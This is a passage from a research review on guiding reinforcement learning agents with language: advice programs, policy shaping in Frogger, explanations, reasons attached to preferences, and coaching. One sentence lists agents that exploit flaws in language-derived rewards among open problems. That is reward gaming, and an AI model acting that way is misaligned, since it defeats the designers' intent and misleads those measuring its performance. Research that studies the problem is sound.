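In the early 2020s, researchers began using large language models for this kind of translation, since these models don't need a collection of sentences paired with formal rules for each game. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write advice in RLang, a formal language for describing an environment to reinforcement learners. *RLang* (2022) had already proposed translating English into the language, because it can express more than earlier formal languages.

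The model receives RLang's grammar, some example programs and a description of the task, which may include a strategy in plain English. It writes both the rules and the tests they depend on. For "key ahead", it writes a few lines of code that check the square in front of the agent. In 1994, designers had to write these tests by hand for "near" and "west". Kadkol and Wong watched the resulting program play and described any failures to the model in English. The program needed no corrections for the simplest task and about six for the longest, in which the agent has to clear a blocked door, unlock it and fetch a box.

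The programs still contained mistakes, and some agents got stuck in loops. In a condensed program for unlocking a door, the rule for opening a locked door comes before the rule for picking up the key and doesn't check whether the agent has the key. An agent that followed only these rules and reached the door without the key would keep trying to open it forever.

The learner can recover from such mistakes because it follows the program only some of the time. At the start of training, it takes the program's advice on a quarter of its moves, acts at random on another quarter, and uses its own estimates for the rest. The first two shares then shrink to 2.5% each. Kadkol and Wong also used the program's behaviour to give the learner initial estimates of which situations were promising, without favouring any action.

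One test of recovery started with a program that fetched a box from behind a locked door perfectly, then replaced one of its skills with random moves. With the skill of walking to the door spoiled, the program alone scored about 0.56, but the learner reached about 0.9. With the skill of finding the box spoiled, the program scored only about 0.2, and the learner needed nearly all of the training to get close to 0.9. A learner with no advice stayed near zero in both cases. Random moves are a mild kind of bad advice because they sometimes succeed, unlike a rule that is consistently wrong. The program could also see the whole room and use ready-made routines such as "go to the key", while the learner with no advice could do neither.

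Other systems query a language model for advice during play. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) adds the model's suggestions to what the agent observes, so the agent can learn when to ignore them. In a sample of 30 suggestions, 73% matched the best action. Some errors occurred because the model misread the grid, which it received as text. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model identifies the objects in a conversational request, such as one to avoid bumping into plants, and the system penalizes the agent for touching them.

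Language models are now also used to turn words into reward. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Eureka, a system in which a model writes a reward function as code, then revises it using a summary of the training. Eureka tests hundreds of candidates in simulation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) instead diagnoses why a reward failed and has the model fix that fault. It also notes that most designers add bonuses for subgoals, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. Unlike LEARN's potentials, such a bonus can change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) automates the safer potential-based form with a model that handles both images and text.

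Even with better translation, the words may not match what the agent can sense. *Reward-Zero* (2026) still lists brittle grounding among the open problems of language-based rewards, along with biases in the rewards that models produce and agents that exploit flaws in those rewards.

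## The Frogger experiments on unseen maps

Most of the experiments described so far measured how advice affects learning in the game the teacher had in mind. In their 2017 study, Harrison and colleagues collected descriptions of moves on one map of the arcade game Frogger and used them to guide agents learning on three other maps. They concluded that language provides knowledge for unseen environments that "cannot be obtained by simply looking at past observations". They based this on a comparison between their system and an agent that had the same recorded moves but no words, so the conclusion depends on how well that agent could use the moves.

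In Frogger, a frog has to get from the bottom of a grid to the top, past rows of moving cars and across water on floating logs. In this version, the frog can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The agent earns 100 points when the frog reaches the top. It loses 10 points when the frog dies by being hit by a car, falling into the water or leaving the map, and 1 point for any other move.

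### Policy shaping

The system builds on policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced in 2013. In their version, a teacher watches the agent and labels some of its moves "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods usually converted such labels into extra reward, but Griffith and colleagues treated them as evidence about which action is best. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state, and let C be the chance that any one label is correct. The probability that the action is good is then

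C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.7, one "right" gives a probability of 0.7, and three give about 0.93. An action with no labels gets 0.5. The agent multiplies the teacher's probabilities by its own, which come from its Q-values, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(a) = P_own(a) · P_teacher(a) / Σ P_own(a′) · P_teacher(a′)

Suppose the agent's own probabilities for three actions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher's input gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying each pair gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.04, which add up to 0.32. Dividing by 0.32 gives about 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13. The agent now favours the second action, but it still tries the first almost a third of the time, so it can discover if the teacher was wrong.

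In a state with no labels, the teacher gives every action a value of 0.5, which leaves the agent's own probabilities unchanged. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) note that with very little critique the method is almost identical to Q-learning.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method with simulated teachers. On a four-by-four Frogger grid with a correct label after every move, it scored 0.45, where 0 matches a learner with no teacher. The best of three other ways to use the same labels scored 0.16. When only one move in ten received a label, the method's score fell to 0.02. Each label applies to only one action in one state, and even a six-by-six grid with four cars had 33,360 states. The teacher might have to start again on a new map, which Harrison and colleagues wanted to avoid.

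### From remarks to advice

Their method replaces the teacher's labels with a model that can give advice in any state. It works as follows.

1. A teacher plays on one map and describes each move. The system stores the remark, the move and the three-by-three block of squares around the frog.
2. An encoder-decoder network, a type of neural network common in machine translation, learns to reconstruct the view and the move from the remark. The encoder turns the words into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns the numbers into a description of the squares and the move.
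3. On a new map, the system combines the frog's current view with each possible move and each stored remark. For every combination, the network calculates the log probability of reconstructing that view and move from that remark. The system picks the remark with the highest value.
4. The system feeds this remark back into the network to get a probability for each move.
5. The agent multiplies these probabilities by its own, as in ordinary policy shaping.

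People give the agent no new advice on the unseen map, so its advice depends on this search through earlier remarks. One of the study's training sets had 1,433 examples. With five possible moves, the search could involve up to 7,165 combinations of example and move for a single view.

The fourth step uses the formula

P_advice(a) = e^(L(s, a, i)/τ) / Σ e^(L(s, a′, i)/τ)

where L(s, a, i) is the log probability of view s and move a for the chosen remark i, and the sum runs over all moves a′. The temperature τ controls how strongly the advice favours one move. The table continues the example above, with the agent's own probabilities still at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

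| Temperature τ | Advice | Combined with the agent's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09, 0.82, 0.09 | 0.15, 0.79, 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.31, 0.56, 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.27, 0.46, 0.27 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.32, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.48, 0.32, 0.19 |

As τ rises, the advice approaches one third for each action and stops making a difference. Harrison and colleagues found that the method worked well when τ started small and increased during training, so that the agent followed the advice at first and later relied on its own experience. This protects the agent from bad advice but also reduces the influence of good advice at the same rate. The network doesn't learn from the agent's rewards, so it would give the same bad advice on the next map.

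The formula's advice also doesn't reflect whether the network recognises a situation. Log probabilities of −1.6, −0.5 and −1.6 produce advice of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. So do −41.6, −40.5 and −41.6, although even the best remark then fits the view extremely badly. With labels, by contrast, an unfamiliar state has no effect on the agent's choice.

### Simulated teachers and three new maps

Real people make mistakes that are hard to control in an experiment, so Harrison and colleagues simulated the teachers. They trained 1,000 reinforcement-learning agents, starting from random positions on the training map, to move forward one row without being hit. They chose this short task so that the recorded moves would not depend on a strategy for crossing that particular map. They kept only the three-by-three view to stop the network from connecting a remark with irrelevant squares further away.

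A grammar then generated a sentence about each move. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *Rationalization*. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played Frogger and obtained 225 pairs of moves and remarks. They used these pairs to write rules for choosing a type of sentence based on the state before the move, the move and the state after it. Each rule can produce many sentences.

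To imitate unreliable teachers, Harrison and colleagues made two training sets from the same recorded moves. The grammar used a randomly chosen rule 20% of the time in one set and 40% in the other. After they removed duplicates, the sets contained 1,433 and 1,497 examples. The most common sentence made up only about 2% of either set. The three-page version they published in 2018 gives the chance of *incorrect* feedback as 60% or 80%. This is probably a mistake, because the longer paper gives these as the rates of correct feedback, and the researchers expected the 80% set to work better.

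These errors were also milder than a bad player's mistakes. The grammar sometimes described a move wrongly, but the move came from an agent that had learned to dodge obstacles. The experiment therefore tested whether the system could cope with wrong descriptions of mostly sound moves, and left untested whether it could recover from a teacher who recommended dangerous ones.

On the three test maps, each space had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of containing an obstacle. Every map had a deterministic version and a stochastic version, in which 20% of the time the frog made a different move from the one it had chosen. Agents trained for 5,000 episodes on the deterministic maps and 25,000 on the stochastic ones. The researchers evaluated them every 100 episodes and averaged the scores over 100 runs.

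The experiments compared four agents. Two used advice, each from a different training set. The third used the recorded views and moves, without any sentences, as positive feedback for policy shaping, with a temperature that reduced their influence over time. The fourth was an ordinary Q-learning agent with no outside help.

### The advised agents learned fastest

Harrison and colleagues present the results as learning curves, which they describe as follows.

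| Test map | Deterministic version | Stochastic version |
|---|---|---|
| 25% obstacles | Both advised agents converged fastest, and the one with more errors did better | Both advised agents did best |
| 50% obstacles | Both advised agents converged much faster than the others | Only the advised agents converged |
| 75% obstacles | Both advised agents were far ahead, and the one with more errors did better | Both advised agents were far ahead |

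The agent with recorded moves beat plain Q-learning on all three deterministic maps and two of the three stochastic ones, so the recordings helped on new maps even without words.

Surprisingly, the agent with 40% errors beat the one with 20% on two maps. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the network had memorised parts of the cleaner training set, and that the additional errors acted as regularisation, making exact memorisation harder and so helping the network generalise. Chance could also explain the result. Averaging over 100 runs evens out luck in the agents' exploration, but not in the training of the networks if the researchers trained only one on each set. On the stochastic maps, the two agents performed about equally well.

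Either way, doubling the share of wrong sentences did not consistently make the advice worse. This shows that the system tolerates errors, but also makes it less certain that the agents benefited from the sentences' meaning. A third training set with every sentence from a random rule, similar to the mismatched-advice control described earlier, would have helped to settle this.

### A network without the words

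The study's main weakness is the agent that had only recorded moves. Harrison and colleagues do not explain what it did when the current view matched none of its recordings. Under the usual rule for policy shaping, every action would get the same probability, and the agent would explore like an ordinary Q-learner. If the agent needed an exact match, a single extra car in a corner of the view could leave it without help. The advised agents received a recommendation in every view because their network could generalise.

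The study therefore added sentences and a neural network at the same time. None of the agents used a network trained on the same views and moves without the sentences.

The formula for advice shows why such an agent matters. L(s, a, i) is the log of P(s, a | i), the probability of the view and the move given the remark. When τ is 1, the formula divides this probability by its sum over all moves, which gives

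P_advice(a) = P(s, a | i) / P(s | i) = P(a | s, i)

This is the probability that a demonstrator would make move a in view s, given the remark. Without the remark, it becomes P(a | s), which a network can learn by imitating the recorded moves. A network that didn't use the remarks could still give sensible advice on a new map, since it could learn from the recordings not to move the frog into cars.

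The results show that a network trained on moves and descriptions from one map can speed up learning on other maps, and that it does so better than ordinary policy shaping with the recorded moves. They don't show that the descriptions added anything a network couldn't have learned from the moves alone, so they don't fully support the claim about "past observations".

The words may still have helped, because the grammar's rules group situations in ways human players found natural, such as views with an obstacle at the frog's side. A network trained on the sentences can learn which views belong together, while one trained only on moves has to infer the grouping. However, labelling each view with the number of its grammar rule would convey the same grouping. Besides the controls listed earlier, a fair test would train the same network with sentences, with rule numbers in their place, and with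 neither. If rule numbers worked as well as sentences, the benefit would come from the categories people chose rather than from the English.

The sentences may also have contained facts that were missing from the recorded moves. In earlier work by Ehsan and colleagues, the grammar could use the state after the move. If the Frogger study's grammar did the same, a sentence could show which way a car was travelling even if the three-by-three view did not. The agent given recorded moves instead of sentences would then also have had less information about the game.

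Some of the generalisation came from the researchers' decision to cut the view down to nine squares, which removed most of what differs between one map and another. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) later reported that a Q-learning agent with a table of values learns to play Frogger well from a limited view. That agent saw a seven-by-seven window, so the finding doesn't apply directly to nine squares. But it suggests another useful comparison, in which an agent learns Q-values for small views on the training map and starts with those values on the new maps.

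Harrison and colleagues tried several temperature schedules for the advised agents and for the agent with recorded moves, and their graphs show the best result for each. This treats the agents alike, but it means the researchers chose the schedules based on performance on the test maps. Someone using an agent on a new map would have to choose a schedule in advance.

It is also unclear how real teachers would compare with the simulated ones. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that natural speech varies more than their grammar does, and that people usually explain a move as part of a longer plan instead of commenting on every step. But people can sometimes teach better than a simulated teacher. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 people label moves in Pac-Man and compared their labels with those of a program that knew one winning strategy. On one board, agents averaged 462 points with the people's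 labels, 444 with the program's and 426 with none. The program had marked good moves as wrong when they differed from its strategy.

The test maps were new only in layout. Cars still killed the frog, the controls stayed the same and the goal was still at the top. The agents trained on each test map, so the results show how quickly they learned it, not whether they could succeed on the first attempt. Harrison and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method could help an agent with a similar task in a different domain.

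### Later work with human explanations

Tasrin and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, replaced the artificial sentences with explanations from people. In 2019, Ehsan and colleagues had developed a way to collect such explanations. Their version of Frogger pauses for ten seconds after every move and turns on a microphone so that the player can explain the move. Software transcribes the speech, and players can correct the text immediately or review all their explanations after the game. Players who repeat a move for the same reason can press a button to reuse the previous explanation.

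After training on such explanations, Ehsan and colleagues' system produced some sentences that include a reason, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log". This is closer to the general advice that might help on a new map than "left" alone.

Tasrin and colleagues used the explanations to train an advice generator, which produces a sentence for the current state. A second network turns the sentence into action probabilities. The agent combines these probabilities with the policy it learns from reward using PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps. Because the generator writes a new sentence for each state, the system doesn't have to search through old remarks.

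The follow-up does not test the earlier claim about unseen environments, because its agents played only Frogger and were not tested on unseen maps. They played from screen images, with either frequent or sparse rewards. The only baseline was the same PPO agent without language. Any advantage over that agent could come from the explanations, the human players' moves or the additional networks. No agent received the recorded moves alone, so the follow-up controls for observed behaviour even less well than the original study. The results are again learning curves.

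### Advisers that know when they are unsure

Later systems use policy shaping with other kinds of advisers, and many average the two sets of probabilities instead of multiplying them. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, for example, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise harmful choices in one set of text-based games and used them to steer agents in ten other games. When the classifiers and the agent's policy had equal weight, ethical violations fell from 162% to about 100% of a random player's, but the average score also fell, from 29.7 to 15.6. The agents had already trained on those ten games, so only the classifiers had to generalise to unseen games.

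Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, addressed the problem of advice that is equally strong whether or not the adviser recognises the situation. Their adviser is BERT, a small language model by current standards. It reads a written description of a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, and it predicts the next move. The system runs BERT several times with different parts of the network switched off at random, then averages the predictions. It measures the adviser's uncertainty by the entropy H of this average, which is low when one action stands out and high when the probabilities are nearly equal. The combined policy is

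P(a) = (1 − H) · P_advice(a) + H · P_own(a)

If H is scaled to run from 0 to 1, advice of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 has an H of about 0.87. An agent whose own probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would then use 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20, so the advice barely changes them. More confident advice of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02 has an H of about 0.18, and the agent would use 0.11, 0.84 and 0.05. How much the advice influences the agent therefore depends on the situation and not only on how long the agent has trained. However, an adviser can be confident and wrong, and Shoaeinaeini and Harrison found that BERT remained overconfident after training for the task.

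In *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a larger grid. They trained BERT on a planning program's moves in an eight-by-four grid, then used it to guide agents in four-by-four and eight-by-eight grids. The table shows how many of 1,000 training episodes succeeded.

| Agent | Four by four | Eight by eight |
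|---|---|---|
| PPO with no adviser | 59 | 0 |
| Q-learning | 824 | 414 |
| PPO with BERT, no uncertainty estimate | 940 | 723 |
| PPO with BERT and uncertainty estimate | 999 | 997 |

The last agent failed only three times in the larger grid. Since PPO updated the policy after every 50 episodes, the agent must have succeeded in at least 47 of the first 50, before it had learned anything from reward. So nearly all of its early skill came from the adviser, which had never trained in a grid of that size. The transfer was fairly easy, because the key, door and goal were in corresponding positions in every grid, and all the experiments used the same random seed.

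BERT learned this skill by imitating a planner. The text it read described the grid but did not recommend moves, so it learned from demonstrations rather than advice, as this report uses those terms. The results table also has no imitation network that received the grid as numbers instead of text. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a network can apply what it learned from demonstrations to a new layout than that describing the grid in words helps it do so.

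## Explanations and coaching compared with reward and demonstrations

The Frogger experiments did not include an agent that had an equally capable network and learned from the recorded moves without the sentences. *Ask Your Humans* (Chen, Gupta and Marino, 2020) included such an agent and used instructions that came from people instead of a grammar.

### Typed instructions and unseen crafts

Their game takes place on a five-by-five grid, where the agent gathers materials and makes objects, as in Minecraft. To make cobblestone stairs, for example, it has to pick up a pickaxe, mine some cobblestone and take it to a workbench. A locked door may stand in the way. The objects' positions change in every game. The agent has 100 moves and earns a reward only when it finishes the object.

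Online workers typed an instruction such as "Grab the pickaxe", carried it out, then typed the next one. They had to redo a game if they wrote single moves such as "press left". The resulting dataset contains 5,601 games and 35,901 instructions, covering 14 crafts.

The agent consists of two networks. The first takes the state and the goal and generates an instruction. The second chooses a move, using the state and the first network's internal representation of the instruction. Both learn to imitate the workers, and the second then continues to learn from reward. During the test, the agent receives no advice, only the name of the object to make, and generates its own instructions.

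Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 35 crafts for which it had received no demonstrations, instructions or rewards. These crafts involved familiar rules and materials. For example, an agent that had learned to make cobblestone stairs and iron ingots might have to make a cobblestone ingot.

| What the agent learned from | 18 two-step crafts | 17 longer crafts | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 46% | 0% | 23% |
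| Reward and demonstrations | 81% | 27% | 55% |
| The same, plus predicting the next state | 33% | 10% | 22% |
| The same, plus reconstructing the current state | 55% | 4% | 30% |
| The same, plus instructions | 98% | 38% | 69% |

The figures for longer crafts are approximate, since they come from the rounded averages in the other columns.

Adding instructions to the same demonstrations and rewards raised success from 55% to 69%. The agents that predicted or reconstructed states also had an additional network. They matched the agent with instructions on the training crafts but did much worse on the unseen ones, so more computation is unlikely to explain the result. But the typed instructions also showed where one step ended and the next began, and which steps in different crafts were the same. Numbering the steps would have conveyed this without English, and the study has no such control.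 The comparison also doesn't account for the extra human work the instructions took.

The agent without instructions also had some help from language. All the agents received the names of crafting items as word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect how people use a word in text. Every agent therefore received "cobblestone ingot" as a combination of two familiar words, which may be why the agent trained with only demonstrations and reward could complete 81% of the two-step games.

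In another test, Chen and colleagues gave agents demonstrations of three more crafts but no reward for making them. With all the available demonstrations, the agent with instructions completed the three-step crafts 74% of the time, compared with 22% for the agent without. With only 20 to 40 demonstrations of each craft, completion rates were lower and the gap between the agents was less consistent.

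Reward during training mattered more than instructions. Agents that only imitated the workers scored 0% on every unseen craft, with or without language. The researchers later found a bug that had lowered some of their imitation results on the training crafts. Their corrected estimate for imitation with language was about 40% on one-step crafts. They gave no corrected estimate for imitation without language.

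One result in the study is doubtful evidence about language. When agents trained further on three new crafts with rewards but no demonstrations, the agent without instructions scored 0% on all three, including a two-step craft. Its lowest score on any two-step craft before further training had been 18%, so something probably went wrong during that training.

### Predicting explanations

The crafting agent used its own instructions to choose its moves. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, instead trained agents to predict explanations that had no direct influence on their actions. The network that predicted the words and the network that chose the moves shared vision and memory. To predict the word "striped", the agent had to represent stripes in that shared part, and its policy could then use that representation.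 The agents received no explanations during the test.

The agents had to find the odd one out among four objects in a room. For example, one object might be green and the other three purple, while two were pentagons and two were triangles. The agent earned a point for choosing the green one. It had to compare all four objects, because an agent that had seen only one of the two triangles could mistake it for the odd one out.

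A program wrote the explanations. When the agent stood next to an object, it had to predict a sentence such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After its choice, it had to predict why the choice was right or wrong, as in "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Lampinen and colleagues also count the object descriptions as explanations, because the descriptions name features that matter to the task.

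In flat, two-dimensional rooms, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91% of the time and those trained without them 62%. In three-dimensional rooms, where the agent could see only part of the room at once, the figures were 93% and 30%. Choosing at random gives 25%. In the flat rooms, the agents trained without explanations learned to spot an object in an unusual position and, less reliably, one of an unusual colour, but made little progress with shape or texture. When only position and colour could matter, they learned just as fast as the agents trained with explanations.

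In a harder version, the agent had to discover which feature counted. In the first three of four rounds, it had a wand that could change the colour, shape or texture of one object. For example, if it made an object the only blue one, chose it and earned a point, then colour counted. The last round was worth ten points and had no wand. Agents trained with explanations got the last round right at least 90% of the time, while the others stayed at chance. The explanations had named the relevant feature during training, but in the test the agents had to find it by experiment.

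### When experience fits several rules

Most of these tests used new rooms much like the training rooms. In another experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of these features. In the test, however, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

| Explanations in training mentioned | Chose unique colour | Chose unique shape | Chose unique texture |
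|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no explanations) | 55% | 24% | 15% |
| Colour | 96% | | |
| Shape | | 88% | |
| Texture | | | 86% |

The rewards were the same in all four conditions, so the difference must have come from the explanations. Harrison and colleagues claimed that language can provide knowledge that past observations cannot. This experiment supports that claim better than their own experiment did, because the agent's experience was consistent with three rules and the explanations singled out one.

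However, a demonstration could also have identified the rule. If a teacher had chosen the object with the unique shape in a room where another object had the unique colour, that choice would have ruled out colour as the basis for the rule. The 2022 study compared explanations with reward but had no agent that learned from demonstrations.

Its controls for other causes are unusually thorough:

- Explanations drawn at random, which often had nothing to do with the room, gave no benefit. Predicting well-formed sentences was therefore not enough.
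- Explanations that were true of the room but unrelated to the agent's behaviour led to slower learning in the basic task, and to none in the task with the wand.
- Reconstructing the image, which supplies far more information than a sentence, did not replace explanations.
- Half the training episodes in another condition named a property, such as "red", and rewarded the agent for choosing the matching object. This did not noticeably help it find the odd one out.

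The main results come from only three to five training runs per condition, and some of the controls from two, although the largest differences far exceed the variation between runs. A bigger limitation is that every sentence followed a template with one fixed word for each feature, which makes it much like a set of labels. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the same features without language would probably work too. The experiments show that pointing out the right features helps, whether or not a person does it in English.

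Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to demonstrations a year later in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, which trained agents to imitate an expert. Several features always occurred together in training, so the expert's recorded behaviour, like reward, left it unclear which feature mattered. Predicting explanations again resolved this ambiguity and helped the agents generalise.

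But the 2023 study also found that what agents learn from demonstrations can carry over to new situations without any words. In one experiment, each episode had five variables with new, hidden causal links between them. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and used what it had learned to make one variable as large as possible. Agents that had only imitated the expert still earned close to the highest possible reward in a test where variable D was the main influence on variable E, although D had never influenced E in training. They had learned to experiment before acting, which works whatever the links are, so a demonstration can teach something general if it shows how to find out what to do.

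### Reasons for a preference

People can also teach an agent by watching two short clips of its behaviour and choosing the better one. A network called a reward model learns from these choices to estimate reward, and the agent then trains on those estimates. Each choice shows which clip was better but not why. If the robot always picks up a large red box in the better clips and a small blue box in the worse ones, the model may learn to reward red even if the person was choosing by size.

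Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and a trainable network turns the clip into another list, φ. The system then splits φ into a part that lies in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

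The reward for each part is its dot product with θ, which represents the task description. Suppose the better clip is (2, 3), the worse one is (1, 1), the reason is (1, 0) and θ is (0.8, 0.6). The better clip's reward is 3.4 and the worse one's is 1.4. The reason accounts for 0.8 of the 2.0 difference, and the rest accounts for 1.2. The stricter version of the method penalizes the square of that 1.2, so training pushes the model towards attributing the difference to size alone. A looser version only requires the reason to account for more of the difference than the rest.

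In the main tests, a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour within each training task, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. The table compares a reward model trained on several tasks without reasons with one trained using the stricter version of the method. It shows how often each model gave the better clip a higher reward. Guessing would give 50%.

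| Test | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube, two training tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Placing a cube, two training tasks | 82% | 94% |
| Average of four tasks | 86% | 88% |
| Picking up a cube, camera images, two training tasks | 17% | 71% |
| Picking up a cube, camera images, four training tasks | 53% | 96% |
| New task: moving a puck with no wall in the way | 55% | 66% |

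Reasons helped most with camera images. The model without them had clearly learned to follow colour, since its score of 17% is far worse than guessing. When the model received the cubes' sizes and colours directly, reasons made little difference to the four-task average, and in one of those tasks the model without reasons did better. The last row shows transfer to a task absent from training. Reasons helped only modestly there, since the model with them still ranked a third of the pairs wrongly.

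More comparisons did not always make up for missing reasons. For picking up a cube, 200 comparisons with reasons gave an accuracy of 73%, and 2,000 without reasons gave 69%. Attaching reasons to only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons was enough to reach 78%. For placing a cube, more comparisons did make up for the missing reasons.

All of these reasons came from a program, which chose the better clip and supplied a reason known to be relevant. In the transfer test, it drew reasons from the components of the simulator's reward formula, favouring those in which the better clip had the largest advantage. A person watching a robot doesn't have access to that formula, and may give a reason that sounds right but had little to do with the choice.

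Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did use reasons from people, who picked them from a list that included "safe clearance" and "shorter path". The 350 comparisons showed a simulated vehicle driving around obstacles. As in the odd-one-out experiments, the model learned to predict the reasons as an additional output. The researchers tested the resulting policies on four new layouts.

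Nayak and colleagues tested two weights for the human reward relative to the task's own reward. Adding reasons raised the success rate from 67% to 73% at the lower weight and from 65% to 68% at the higher one. A simple penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards, without reasons, raised it more, to 75% and 82% respectively. Combining the two gave 78% and 73%. Three people who compared the vehicle's paths without knowing which policy had produced them also liked the penalty's results at least as much as those from adding reasons. Human reasons may therefore have helped partly by keeping the reward model from overfitting its few examples. Training on randomly assigned reasons would have tested this, but Nayak and colleagues report no such control.

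### Coaching an agent, then removing the coach

Explanations and reasons tell an agent what matters about something it has seen. A coach tells it what to do next. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, trained agents to follow a coach and later to manage without one, in three stages:

1. Grounding. The agent practises on simple tasks while a program gives it advice and rewards it for following that advice.
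2. Improvement. A coach advises the agent through a new task. The system records the agent's states and moves, then trains a separate policy to make the same moves in those states without seeing the advice. This is the distillation that gives the method its name.
3. Evaluation. The distilled policy performs the new task alone.

Agents can learn to follow simple advice, such as a direction for every step, by trial and error, but more abstract advice is harder. The researchers therefore had an agent that already understood simple advice produce the right moves, then trained it to make the same moves when it received abstract advice.

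Watkins and colleagues compare the effort of different kinds of teaching by counting "advice units". Each piece of advice, each reward and each demonstrated move counts as one unit. In a maze that takes 100 moves, a full demonstration uses 100 units, while a coach who gives a new target point every ten moves uses ten. The measure assumes that every unit takes a person the same effort, which the researchers say is certainly not true.

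In a simulated maze, the best form of advice was 8 times as efficient as demonstrations and over 20 times as efficient as frequent rewards. These figures include the advice used for grounding, spread over four test mazes. The researchers concluded that grounding was worthwhile with only four mazes. Their figures imply that fewer would have been enough, because if grounding and advice for all four took an eighth of the effort of demonstrating them, that was less than the effort of demonstrating one average maze. For a simulated four-legged robot, they expected grounding to become worthwhile only with many more test environments than the three they tried.

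The best advice in the mazes was a pair of coordinates giving the next point relative to the agent's current position; none of the advice was in words. The same points were much harder to learn from when given as positions in the maze, even though the agent could have converted them by subtracting its own position. An instruction like "three to the right and two up" means the same in any maze, so an agent that understands it in one can follow it in another.

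The agent therefore carried over only its ability to follow directions. The coach already knew the way through each new maze and gave new advice there, like the teachers in Yu and colleagues' simulations. The distilled policy was then tested in the same maze where the coaching took place. The experiment shows that advice can reduce the effort needed to teach a new task, but it doesn't show that advice from one maze helps in another.

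The advice was in English only in BabyAI, where a program gave subgoals such as "Open the blue door". The test tasks included finding a yellow object when no training task had asked for one, and unlocking a door that needed a key. About half the policies that followed abstract advice performed poorly in these tasks until the researchers trained them further. In one task, the agent misinterpreted abstract advice so often that the advice was no more efficient than demonstrations. The distilled policies could also stop improving before mastering a task. In two of the four-legged robot's mazes, the coached policies levelled off, while ordinary reinforcement learning eventually reached near-perfect performance.

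Most of the coaches were programs. In the only tests with people, researchers from the same university coached agents for 30 minutes by clicking on a screen. In BabyAI, with three participants for each method, coaching led to slightly less success and more variable results than demonstrations. Some participants found the clicking awkward, whereas those who gave demonstrations used the familiar arrow keys. The tests with the four-legged robot, which a person can't easily steer leg by leg, had two participants for each method. The robots they coached did about as well as one that had received some 3,000 more units of reward from a program. These samples are too small to show whether the eightfold saving in advice units would save people time.

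### Coaching robots in words

Recent robot systems use the same approach with sentences. In *π0.7* (2026), a person talks a robot through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. A policy trained on the recorded instructions then gives the robot its next instruction, so it can do the task without the person.

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, replaced the human coach with a model that handles images and text. They noticed that simulated kitchen robots could perform single steps but often stalled partway through a longer task. At each stage, the model uses the camera images to pick the next instruction, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove", from a prepared list. The system keeps the successful runs, replaces the coach's instructions with the original description of the whole task, and trains the robot's policy on these runs. The robot then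 works without a coach.

The researchers checked whether the words themselves mattered by restarting stalled robots from identical states. Rewording the description of the whole task made no clear difference, and naming the wrong step made the robot less likely to finish. Naming the right step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete the next part of the task, but that raised the rate by only 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to 13%, so most stalled robots remained stuck.

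Training on coached runs raised the robots' success rate on 18 long tasks in unseen kitchens from 47.4% to 59.3%. An equal amount of data from the robots' own successes gave 51.9%, and human demonstrations gave 49.4%. The coach in the 59.3% result read a description of the simulator's state. Coaching from camera images alone gave 56.8%.

This is a better comparison than most because only a fifth of the training data differed between the policies. However, the robot had already trained on human demonstrations from the same benchmark, so it may have had little to gain from more of them. The comparison with the robot's own successful runs is more informative. The lead there was 7.4 points, or 5.5 when Tao and colleagues combined two training runs. The test used new kitchens but the same tasks as training. Surprisingly, robots that had no further training but kept the image-based coach during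 the test completed only 41.9% of attempts, fewer than with no coach. The coach was useful mainly for producing successful runs to learn from, since the system could discard the failures.

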